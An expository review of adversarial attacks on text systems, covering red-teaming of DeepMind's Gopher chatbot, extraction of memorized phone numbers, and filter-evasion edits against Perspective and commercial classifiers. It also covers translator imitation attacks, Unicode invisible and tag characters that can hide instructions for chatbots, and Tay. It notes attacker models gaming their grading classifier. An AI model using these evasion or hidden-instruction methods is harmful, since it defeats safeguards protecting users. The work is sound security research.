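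A higher success rate did not always come with a large loss of variety. When a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher wrote the questions, plain prompting succeeded 4.3% of the time. Prompting it with earlier successful questions, chosen with a very strong preference for the best ones, raised this to 13.4%. Self-BLEU, which is higher when the questions are more alike, rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, which made them less like a well-meaning user's questions.

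Reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty roughly matched the human questions in both success and variety, but the comparison favors the red model, which had trained on the target chatbot's replies. The crowd workers had written their questions for other chatbots, and the test used only the openings of their conversations, so they could not adapt to those replies. Matching these reused questions is easier than matching a person who is attacking the chatbot live.

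The two approaches also found different failures. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies from the chatbot, 37 did not appear in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

### Training text and phone numbers

A chatbot can also do harm by repeating private text from its training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had already recovered such text from GPT-2 without access to its parameters. They generated 600,000 passages and looked for ones with low perplexity, meaning that GPT-2 predicted them well. Low perplexity alone was a poor guide, because endlessly repeated phrases have it too. One of the better tests compared a passage's perplexity with how much ordinary compression software could shrink it. Such software shrinks repetitive text a lot but random characters very little, so a passage that GPT-2 predicts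 well but that compresses poorly probably comes from the training data.

Carlini and colleagues selected 1,800 candidate passages and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 contained memorized training text. Of these, 32 included contact details, half of them for private individuals. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorized more than smaller ones. According to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), the attack verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. This figure is a minimum because the researchers checked only a small fraction of the passages they generated.

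DeepMind's researchers could check every reply against Gopher's training data, which an outside attacker could not do. Among the replies to the 500,000 plain questions, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words from that data. In 821 of these, the repeated words appeared only once in the data, so even rare text could leak. Some matches were harmless, since 106 of them answered requests for a quotation. In a more troubling case, the chatbot presented a blogger's favorite books as its own favorites.

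To look for contact details, the researchers changed the prompt to request questions about a person's phone number. The chatbot gave phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies. These replies contained 2,790 different numbers, 479 of which appeared in the training data, including about 200 helplines. In one reply, the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own. Another 72 numbers appeared exactly once in the training data, and some of these were real cell phone numbers. A similar search found 749 email addresses from the training data, and another found one Social Security number that may have been real.

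### Groups and longer conversations

Researchers who study bias usually choose the groups to compare in advance, as Sheng and colleagues did with GPT-2. Perez and colleagues had Gopher suggest both the groups and templates for hostile questions, then put each group's name into the templates. Some of the suggested groups were useless, including gnomes and people who like brunch. The share of offensive replies varied widely by group. The chatbot spoke favorably of Jains and Sufi Muslims but often made offensive remarks about white men. The researchers suspected that its prompt led it to favor minorities with matching values. Part of the variation may also come from the classifier, which could be stricter about some groups than others.

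For longer conversations, the red model and the chatbot took turns, with up to eight messages each. Perez and colleagues generated 4,000 conversations with each of several methods. With every method designed to provoke the chatbot, offensive replies became more common as the conversation went on. The more consecutive offensive messages there had been, the more likely the next one was to be offensive. They concluded that a chatbot should end an offensive conversation as soon as possible. This is sensible advice, but the pattern doesn't prove that one offensive reply causes the next, because a conversation with several offensive replies may be about a more provocative subject. Replacing an offensive reply with a harmless one and continuing the conversation would directly test whether the reply had an effect.

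### Relying on the classifier

The counts of offensive replies all depend on the classifier. Most replies were harmless, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce about 4,800 false alarms, a quarter of the 18,444 apparent failures. One of the replies the classifier most confidently rated as offensive said the world would be better off if someone had killed Hitler as a baby.

The researchers found and corrected an error in their classifier, which had labeled the red model's questions offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In its training data, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, people wrote the odd-numbered messages, which were more often offensive, so the classifier had learned to use a message's position as a clue. Putting "Hello" before each question moved the question to an even-numbered position, where the training data had chatbot messages, and the excess disappeared.

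Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because the same classifier supplied the reward and measured success. Some of the 42.3% may therefore come from questions that caused classifier errors. Human reviewers can remove false alarms afterward, but they never see the failures that the classifier misses.

A search that finds nothing is also limited evidence of safety. If 500,000 random questions had produced no failures, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 6 in a million. At that rate, a chatbot answering 100 million such questions a day might still fail about 600 times. The estimate would also cover only questions from the same source and failures that the classifier can detect. For example, the software that searched for home addresses looked for a number followed by a name from a list of 20,000 cities, so it would have missed an address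 that gave only the street. It found only one address, apparently invented, and the researchers concluded that the risk was low. Perez and colleagues presented their method as an addition to human testing, partly because an attacker needs only one success and may look for a kind of harm that developers did not expect.

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, objected more basically that a search adds little if a classifier can already recognize the failures, because developers can use that classifier to filter the training data or the chatbot's replies. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, replied that filtering replies takes a lot of computation, because a system may have to generate several before one passes, and sometimes none will. Finding failures before release lets developers train the model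 to avoid them. The objection is strongest when a search only counts bad replies. It is weaker when the questions help developers find the cause of a failure, as with the joke in Gopher's training data.

Casper and colleagues proposed that people examine a sample of the model's output, decide what counts as a failure and label examples before training a classifier. They tested this by searching for prompts that made GPT-3 state falsehoods. With a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims, the red model learned to write toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably labeled false. The researchers collected labels for 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements and added a third category for statements that were neither clearly true nor clearly false. With the new classifier, the red model wrote prompts about US politics, and some replies touched on common subjects of misinformation.

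### Keeping attacks varied

Later researchers rewarded variety directly instead of relying on a penalty. In one experiment, Casper and colleagues gave the red model an extra reward for prompts that differed from one another. Without that reward, the model wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them drew a toxic reply. Hong and colleagues rewarded prompts that differed in wording and meaning from all the earlier ones. Their method produced more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning and succeeded at least as often. They also varied the strength of the older penalty and found no setting that gave both high success and high variety.

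The new reward did not make the classifier more reliable. Hong and colleagues reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a safety-trained version of Llama 2, but the examples they printed look like polite, confused refusals. The classifier gave an 85% probability of being toxic to a reply that a question about what children can do for their parents made no sense. A varied set of prompts counted as successful may therefore reflect various classifier errors rather than toxic replies.

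*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used a language model to list many different goals, then trained a second model to write attacks for each one. In the fullest version, the second model made several attempts at a goal and received a higher reward when an attempt differed from the earlier ones. The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo. The variety score is based on the similarity of the attacks' embeddings, and a higher score means more varied attacks.

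| Method | Success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement learning as in 2022 | 96% | 0.02 |
| Reward for novelty, as in Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 |
| Separate goals and a reward for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 |

The first two rows repeat the pattern from Gopher in a more extreme form. "Success" here means only that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply, so the last two rows look like a better compromise than they are. Beutel and colleagues also measured how often the attacks achieved their assigned goals, and the rates were 15% with separate goals alone and 3% with the added reward for variety. The attacking model had largely learned to trigger the moderation classifier rather than achieve the goals. They warned that such a model can earn its reward by exploiting the grader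 instead of the target.

Lack of variety in the attacks was still a problem in 2026. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that adding a term favoring variety slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack used in training and raised it on other kinds, but with some settings it made training collapse. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained the attacker and the target in alternation, so that each adapted to the other. The attacks still became more alike, and two recent remedies did not prevent this.

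In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the loss of variety in three training runs with small open models. The attacks on each goal became 37% to 39% less varied, while the success rate of the first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The attacks had also grown longer, and longer attacks tend to score as more similar. Comparing only attacks of similar length reduced the estimated loss to 28% to 32%. Attacks that framed a request as fiction or a hypothetical, much like the questions about being invisible, made up 14% of the early successes and 63% of the late ones.

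In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava kept the target fixed, and the attacks became less varied even sooner. After 12 updates to the attacking model, the attacks retained about 50% of their original variety, compared with 89% when the target was also learning. The narrowing therefore didn't depend on the target learning to block some attacks. Tava attributes it mainly to rewarding the attacking model only for success, the cause Hong and colleagues had also proposed. However, the follow-up had only one run with each kind of target.

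## Attacks on deployed text systems before ChatGPT

DeepMind's researchers attacked a chatbot their own company had built. From 2017, other researchers attacked text systems that companies already offered to the public, including comment filters, translators and search engines. These researchers couldn't inspect the models and usually needed only a public web page or a customer account for their attacks. People outside research also attacked such systems, mostly with simpler tricks.

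### Insults that Perspective missed

When Jigsaw launched its toxicity classifier Perspective in February 2017, it set up a website where anyone could type a sentence and see its score. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting sentences that the site offered as examples and altered the rude words by hand. They put a dot inside a word ("st.upid"), doubled a letter ("idiiot"), swapped two letters ("stuipd") or put spaces between all the letters. The toxicity scores, which had ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, fell to between 0.02 and 0.20.

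An edit that disguised a word in one sentence was likely to disguise it in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of altered insults to reuse. The system also raised false alarms. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to nine sentences, as in "It's not stupid and wrong", all nine still scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

*All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) retested the altered sentences and tried a new attack that removed all the spaces and added the word "love". The table shows the average scores for the nine sentences.

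| Test | Original sentences | Edits from 2017 | No spaces, plus "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 0.85 | 0.14 | not tested |
| 2018 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.34 |

Perspective had become much better at recognizing the old edits. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) attributes Perspective's early improvement to criticism, though Hosseini and colleagues don't report a reply from Google. The new attack brought all nine scores below 0.40, which Perspective labeled "unlikely to be considered toxic".

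The new attack exploits the way many classifiers split text at spaces. Changing "The plot was dull" to "Theplotwasdull love" leaves a word-based classifier with one unknown word and one positive one. A person can still read the joined text with a little effort. Gröndahl and colleagues also tested seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research. The F1 scores of the five word-based classifiers fell to 0.01 or less. The scores of the two character-based classifiers fell less, from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55, because these classifiers could still process parts of the joined words.

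The *New York Times* planned to use Perspective to flag abusive comments for its human moderators. A disguised insult might have reached its target without a moderator seeing it, and a false alarm could have delayed a harmless comment. Neither study measured how often real commenters tried such tricks. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly failed the filter, since an attacker needs several attempts to find an edit that works. They also warned that the website accepted corrections from users, so attackers could submit false ones to make Perspective accept particular insults if Jigsaw trained it on those corrections. They didn't test this.

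Jigsaw updated Perspective again in 2022. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) still found serious weaknesses when they tested it on kinds of toxic language it had previously missed.

### Automated attacks on commercial classifiers

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) automated the search for damaging edits and attacked services from Google, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller companies this way. Most of these services label text as positive or negative, which helps businesses track customers' opinions of their products.

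The attack works much like TextFooler, which appeared a year later, but it first submits each sentence of a review separately to find those that most strongly support the current label. It then tries five changes to each important word in these sentences and keeps the most damaging one. The changes are inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, and substituting a related word.

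The table shows results on film reviews for the first four services and on Wikipedia comments for Perspective. For the last column, Li and colleagues first ran the altered texts through Microsoft's spell checker.

| Service | Success rate | Words changed | Seconds per text | Success after spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 70.1% | 1.9% | 33 | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 8.6% | 99 | 27.1% |
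| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 5.7% | 23 | 32.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 100% | 1.2% | 5 | 20.8% |
| Perspective | 60.1% | 5.6% | 103 | 35.6% |

The attack on Amazon's service changed only about three words in an average review. Crowd workers gave the original label to 94.9% of a sample of altered texts and 95.5% of unaltered texts, so most of the edits didn't change how people labeled the text. The workers noticed 30.1% of the added errors.

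Spell-checking helped a lot, but the attack was not designed to evade it. Li and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could substitute related words more often, because the checker corrected fewer than 10% of those substitutions.

Texts altered to fool the researchers' own models also fooled the four large companies' sentiment services 14.5% to 39.5% of the time, and Perspective 23.1% to 38.1% of the time.

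The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problems in their next versions, but the study doesn't include a retest. The attack on Perspective is a more realistic threat than the attacks on sentiment classifiers, because people who post abuse have a reason to get past a filter, while most customers who write a hostile review want everyone to know it is hostile.

### Copying a translator in order to attack it

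HotFlip and the trigger searches need gradients, which users of commercial translators can't access. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) got around this by training copies of the translators. They submitted about 4.5 million English sentences to the translators of Google, Bing and Systran, collected the German translations, and trained a separate Transformer on each company's output. On news text, every copy scored within 0.6 BLEU of the original. Google's translator, for example, scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5.

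The translations would have cost $12,803 from Google or $6,000 from Bing at the official prices. Wallace and colleagues estimated that collecting them through a free web page, at five seconds per sentence, would take about 6,200 hours of computer time. That time would cost about $10 on the cheapest rented machines. These estimates don't include the cost of training the copy.

The researchers then attacked the copies with a gradient search like the one for universal triggers. They tried the successful inputs on the real translators in four kinds of attack:

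- Some edits aimed to turn one word of the translation into its opposite. They worked on 77% to 87.5% of sentences with the copies, and 12% to 23% of those successes transferred. Overall, the attack therefore worked on roughly 10% to 19% of sentences with the real translators.
- Other inputs were gibberish that the translator turned into a threat or vulgar text, such as "I will bomb the country" in German. Between 11% and 17.5% of the successes transferred.
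- Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times made Systran's translations almost unrelated to what they had been before, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between the two. Adding seven random tokens left scores of about 60.
- A nonsense phrase made Bing omit both the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 tests.

Attacks developed on a model trained on public translations transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks developed on the copy.

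In one example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google give the temperature as 22°C, which is mild. Mistakes like this could hurt someone who relies on the translation, but the attacker has to control the original text. More plausibly, a sender could use the phrase that made Bing omit text to hide a message from someone who monitors foreign-language text through a translator. The omitted endings in the test included "the secret code is HX532". The copying could also cost the companies money, because a competitor could offer a similar translator without paying to develop one.

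Wallace and colleagues reported the weaknesses to all three companies and gave them a possible defense, but don't describe any response. The defense has the translator choose among 100 candidate translations and sometimes return one that would mislead a model trained to copy the translator. In a simulation, this lowered the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the translator's own score from 34.6 to 33.8.

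### Text that only looks the same

Misspellings are visible to readers, but an attacker can also change the input without changing how it looks. Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns 97 to the Latin letter "a" and 1072 to the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it. Replacing the Latin letter with the Cyrillic one changes the input the model receives, which may turn a familiar word into rare or unknown tokens.

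Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied four ways to exploit this gap:

- Invisible characters, such as a space with no width, can split a word into unfamiliar pieces.
- Look-alike characters from another alphabet can replace ordinary letters. With a Cyrillic "a" in "paypal", Google Translate gave the Russian word for "father".
- Direction controls, which exist for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, can make text appear in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it. In one example, the screen showed "Send money to account 1234", but the French translation gave the account number as 4321.
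- A backspace character can hide the character before it on the screen, while the model still receives both.

The attack chooses its edits with a genetic search, as one of the early synonym attacks did, and needs only the model's output. With five edits, it could make an entailment model return the attacker's chosen label up to 80% of the time. The rate was still 79.6% when the model returned only labels, without probabilities.

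The attack worsened the output of Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and Perspective, but the researchers tested only 20 sentences on each translator and 50 on Perspective. Edits made against one company's translator also worked on the other's. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the open models, including IBM's toxicity classifier, probably because those models ignored the characters or their training data had included them. Two months earlier, *Fall of Giants* (2021) had described a similar attack that used 24 invisible characters. According to *Invisible Threats* (2023), that attack made Google Translate produce wrong results.

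Search engines were also vulnerable. Before reporting the problem to the companies, Boucher and colleagues searched Google for "The meaning of life" and got about 990 million results, but the same phrase with 250 invisible characters returned none. In a later paper, *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues still manipulated results on both Google and Bing.

The researchers worried that a government could hide incitement to violence from a platform's translators and toxicity filters, or that a company could hide bad news in its financial filings from analysts' search tools. Both scenarios were hypothetical. The deletion attack is harder to use because copying text from a screen usually leaves out the hidden characters.

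A general defense is to turn the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software, so that the model receives what a person would see. This stopped all the attacks on one translator except some that used look-alike letters, but it lowered translation quality on ordinary text by 6.2%. Deleting invisible characters is simpler, but some applications need them.

Invisible characters pose a different risk to chatbots, because some models can read them. Unicode includes invisible "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* notes that Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in its Copilot assistant in 2024. In 2025, the security company FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove tag characters, but that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were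 vulnerable. According to Cyber Security News, Google told FireTail that it would take no action.

### Spammers, phishers and activists

Criminals were using invisible characters before researchers tested them on language models. *Fall of Giants* recounts that in late 2018 the security company Avanan discovered phishing emails that got past the protections in Microsoft's Office 365 because their malicious links contained zero-width characters. Recipients who were fooled could have their passwords stolen. Boucher and colleagues found that the developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin had discussed the same trick that year, after it appeared in sextortion scams, which threaten to release sexual material unless the victim pays.

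*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible and look-alike characters could still fool some spam detectors. Both kinds of character stayed intact when sent as real text messages and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

Evading a filter isn't always malicious. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) cites research from 2015 on political activists in China who got around censorship on the social network Weibo. They replaced banned words with others that sounded the same, which readers could understand but a keyword filter would miss.

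These cases show that people used such evasion outside the laboratory, but not how common it was. An attacker who gets past a filter has little reason to publicize it, so public reports probably miss many successes. The attackers needed to know how filters handle text, but they didn't need gradients or copied models.

### Tay

The best-known attack on a chatbot before ChatGPT was on Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft launched on 23 March 2016 to talk to people on Twitter. According to the BBC's *Tay*, Microsoft intended it for 18- to 24-year-olds and took it offline within 24 hours, after it had posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. According to the Wikipedia article *Tay (chatbot)*, it had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then. That figure includes harmless tweets, so it doesn't measure how often the attack worked.

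Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?* (Durusau, 2016) reprints a passage in which Lee took full responsibility and said that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

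Lee did not identify the vulnerability in that passage. Some users told Tay to repeat offensive sentences, and it did. This required only a Twitter account and exploited a product feature, so it doesn't show that Tay had learned anything from users. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay went on to generate offensive posts of its own, which a repeat command can't explain.

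Users may have taught Tay to write such posts. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", but this slogan doesn't show whether Tay's model changed during those hours. Tay could also have picked up offensive language from its original training data, as GPT-2 did later, or reused phrases from the conversation without any lasting change to the model.

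The attack exposed Twitter users to abuse, embarrassed Microsoft and ended the public experiment after a day. Microsoft had reason to expect a better result, because a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, already had 40 million users in China. According to PCWorld, Lee said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could "better anticipate malicious intent".

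## Why the work stayed peripheral until chat products

Before ChatGPT, researchers who attacked text models already had surveys of their field, shared software such as TextAttack, and Dynabench, a public website where people tried to fool models. Their work was still peripheral in that most research on attacking machine learning dealt with images, and most companies that used machine learning paid little attention to attacks of any kind.

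### Papers and products

Adversa, an AI security firm, counted more than 1,500 papers on AI security from 2019 on one preprint site, compared with 56 from 2016, according to Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems*. Of the papers on attacks, 65% concerned vision and 13% language. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found that vision was also the focus of 63% of 88 papers on attacks or defenses at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021.

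For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues searched 223,078 works that cited well-known language-model papers. Only 2,782 of them, or 1.2%, mentioned security, attacks or defenses in the title or abstract. This figure is a rough guide to the years before ChatGPT, because the works date from 2020 to 2024 and the search missed any that used only the word "adversarial".

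Interviews give a better idea of the research's influence on products. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) draws on interviews with 28 organizations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Ten of the organizations used machine-learning services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, so they depended on the supplier to fix any weakness in those models.

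Apruzzese and colleagues list four later studies with similar results. In 2021, many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models. In 2022, the general response to questions about countermeasures was "Why do so?" These studies covered machine learning as a whole, so they can't show whether companies neglected text attacks more than others.

Researchers also did little to bring their results to companies. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found no clear statement in any of them that the researchers had warned the affected company before publishing. Some researchers outside that sample did warn companies, including those who attacked commercial translators and search engines. A few products improved. Perspective got better at recognizing disguised insults, and Facebook used its workers' attacks to build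 a safety classifier for BlenderBot.

### A shortage of targets

The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone used the models under attack. Carlini closed the 2023 talk *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?* by arguing that security doesn't matter for something nobody uses but matters a lot for something everyone uses.

Before late 2022, few members of the public could type whatever they liked into a capable general-purpose model, which helps explain why work on attacking generative models stayed peripheral. Lack of public use doesn't explain the neglect of text systems in general. Millions of people already relied on spam filters, search engines and Google Translate, and attacks on Tay and on comment moderation had shown that people would abuse such systems.

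Text also attracted less research than images, which a shortage of products can't explain. Few image models operated where users could directly choose the input, according to Zou, Wang and colleagues in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, yet Adversa counted five times as many papers on vision as on text. Adversa attributed the difference to images being easier to attack and making more convincing demonstrations. Researchers who replaced words also had to argue about whether the text still meant the same thing.

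### Attackers with a believable motive

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defenses lacked a realistic one. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped establish the standard image test. The group found that well over fifty papers used nearly the same rules: the attacker receives a random input, may change it slightly, and wins if the model makes a mistake.

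Real attackers usually have more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five situations by what the attacker may submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input with visible changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
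| Anything that carries the required content | Spam or working malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The standard rules came closest to the first situation. An attacker may prefer a change that nobody notices, but rarely needs one. Papers often motivated the rules with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that this attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car.

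They also described an attacker who changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defense that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier. Whether such a defense is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur:

break-even share of attacked inputs = c / (c + g)

Here c is the accuracy lost on clean inputs and g is the accuracy gained on attacked ones. For example, training BERT on Charmer's character edits lowered its accuracy on clean reviews by 5.2 points. If the reported success rates apply to reviews that the model labeled correctly, the training raised accuracy under attack by about 36 points. It would therefore reduce total errors only if attackers altered more than about 13% of the reviews. A company that sorts customer feedback has little reason to expect that many, but the training could easily be worthwhile for a spam filter.

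Apruzzese and colleagues found similar economic reasoning among practitioners. The head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why he should prioritize adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past detection. In a case study of a commercial phishing-page detector, the researchers found no evidence that attackers were using adversarial examples against it.

Their case study of Facebook also challenges the common academic assumption that an attacker faces a single classifier that immediately reveals its decision. A spammer on Facebook faces a larger system and may not learn whether, when or why it acted. TextFooler, which needs a probability after every edit, could not work there as designed. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, add that the repeated queries in many attacks would alert a defender. They think reviewers have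 judged attacks too leniently while expecting defenses to be nearly perfect.

This is strong evidence that many published attacks poorly represented real crime, but weaker evidence about why companies ignored them, because many interviewees hadn't considered the subject.

### One method, four purposes

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, applied similar criticism to text in October 2022, six weeks before the release of ChatGPT. They blamed part of the problem on researchers who used adversarial text for four purposes without keeping them apart:

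- Security research looks for weaknesses that a real attacker could exploit.
- Evaluation measures how well a model copes with unfamiliar input.
- Explanation uses failures to learn how a model reaches its decisions.
- Augmentation adds altered texts to the training data to improve the model.

These purposes require different experiments. Texts altered for training should be of high quality, so small changes make sense. A developer who wants to evaluate or explain a model can give researchers full access to it. Someone posting abuse normally sees only whether the post appears, and doesn't care how strange the post looks as long as readers still find it abusive.

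In many papers, researchers claimed to reveal security problems after testing attacks on film reviews or textual entailment tasks. Of 11 earlier attack papers in Chen and colleagues' survey, only three included fake news or hate speech.

The confusion probably made the security claims less convincing. But Jia and Liang's distractor sentences and the Adversarial NLI dataset were mainly meant to measure what models understood, so their lack of influence on product security doesn't count against them.

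### Simple rules against published attacks

For security research, Chen and colleagues rejected the requirement that changes be imperceptible. They argued that an attacker mainly wants to get past the detector, preserve the harmful content and use few queries. Small changes and good grammar matter less, although they admitted that fluent writing helps with spam and fake news. They also objected to attacks that needed probabilities, hundreds of queries or expertise in language processing. In one of their examples, a person could evade a filter by splitting a swear word with a space and adding "peace" three times.

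To test this view, they assembled ten datasets called Advbench, unrelated to the similarly named 2023 list of harmful behaviors. They then wrote a simple attack based on real posts, practitioners' experience and earlier research, including the HotFlip and distractor papers. The attack adds harmless words to the text, then inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters at random until the label changes. The added words depend on the task. For example, the attack adds "Reuters" to unreliable news and "peace" to abusive text.

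The target was BERT, and every attack could see only its decisions. DeepWordBug, from 2018, edits individual characters. The table shows its stronger setting.

| Texts to detect | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | Simple rules | TextFooler queries | Simple-rule queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news | 0.4% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.2% | 1,294 | 300 |
| Satirical news | 2.9% | 30.6% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 1,889 | 324 |
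| Unverified product reviews | 9.0% | 43.0% | 12.4% | 38.7% | 740 | 219 |
| Computer-generated reviews | 18.2% | 94.6% | 68.8% | 97.2% | 360 | 37 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 10.4% | 56.8% | 85.4% | 72.4% | 78 | 18.5 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 12.5% | 40.4% | 57.6% | 64.2% | 202 | 79 |
| Spam (Enron) | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 682 | 57 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 962 | 60 |
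| Sensitive information (EDENCE) | 23.9% | 90.3% | 79.9% | 84.5% | 95 | 21 |
| Sensitive information (FAS) | 17.4% | 92.4% | 77.6% | 82.0% | 131 | 53 |

The simple rules beat TextFooler on all ten datasets and needed fewer queries. But BERT-Attack had a higher success rate than the rules on five of the datasets, and DeepWordBug did on a sixth, the tweets.

Success rates alone overstate how well BERT-Attack worked, because many of its altered texts lost the meaning the attacker intended. On a scale from 0 to 2, people rated its altered abusive texts an average of 0.35 for preserving the harmful meaning, compared with 0.87 for TextFooler, 1.03 for DeepWordBug and 1.98 for the simple rules. On fake reviews, however, DeepWordBug preserved the meaning better than the rules did, scoring 2.00 to their 1.78.

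The rules were less realistic than they sound. For abusive text, the settings added 180 copies of "peace" to tweets that averaged 14 words. The additions alone exceeded 1,000 characters, although Twitter normally allowed only 280. Chen and colleagues chose the settings partly by how well the attack performed, and tested only one model. TextFooler was at a disadvantage because it normally relies on probabilities.

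Their test of a defense supports their argument better. The defense looks for unusually rare replacement words and replaces them with more common ones. It undid 85% of TextFooler's successful attacks on the tweets, but only 13% of those using the simple rules and 1% of DeepWordBug's. A defense built to stop synonym substitutions could therefore miss much cruder attacks.

### Weak attacks and absent refusals

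The spam results suggest that some attacks were too weak. Spammers have an obvious motive to use such attacks, but no method succeeded on more than 6.5% of messages in either spam dataset. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) later found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that older automatic text attacks mostly failed on a safety-trained chatbot.

But weakness can't explain why companies paid so little attention to attacks that worked, such as TextBugger. Low demand may also have kept attacks weak. Kolter (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, says that the 2023 suffix attack on chatbots used gradients in much the same way as HotFlip and AutoPrompt, and calls this about the simplest way to use them. Perhaps researchers would have developed the suffix attack sooner if there had been a widely used chatbot to attack.

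Early generative models had no refusals to overcome, so nobody needed an optimized trigger to get toxic text from them. They were also less useful to someone seeking harmful help. Carlini and colleagues note that models trained only on web text often don't follow instructions, probably because the web contains few instructions followed by answers.

This explanation applies only to generative models, since attackers already had spam and toxicity filters to evade. Some chatbots, including BlenderBot and Anthropic's research models, had safeguards before ChatGPT, but no mass audience. ChatGPT had both, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the interest that followed.

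### Looking back from 2023

Researchers who worked on these attacks mainly credit mass use for the field's growth. Kolter told an audience in December 2023 that he had worked on adversarial attacks for quite a while and thought he was "finally out" before language models drew him back. Zou and colleagues, writing for the AI security company Gray Swan, say everything changed once millions of people could use models that accepted arbitrary input. They say their 2023 suffix attack set off a "gold rush" of research and was cited more than 400 times in less than a year.

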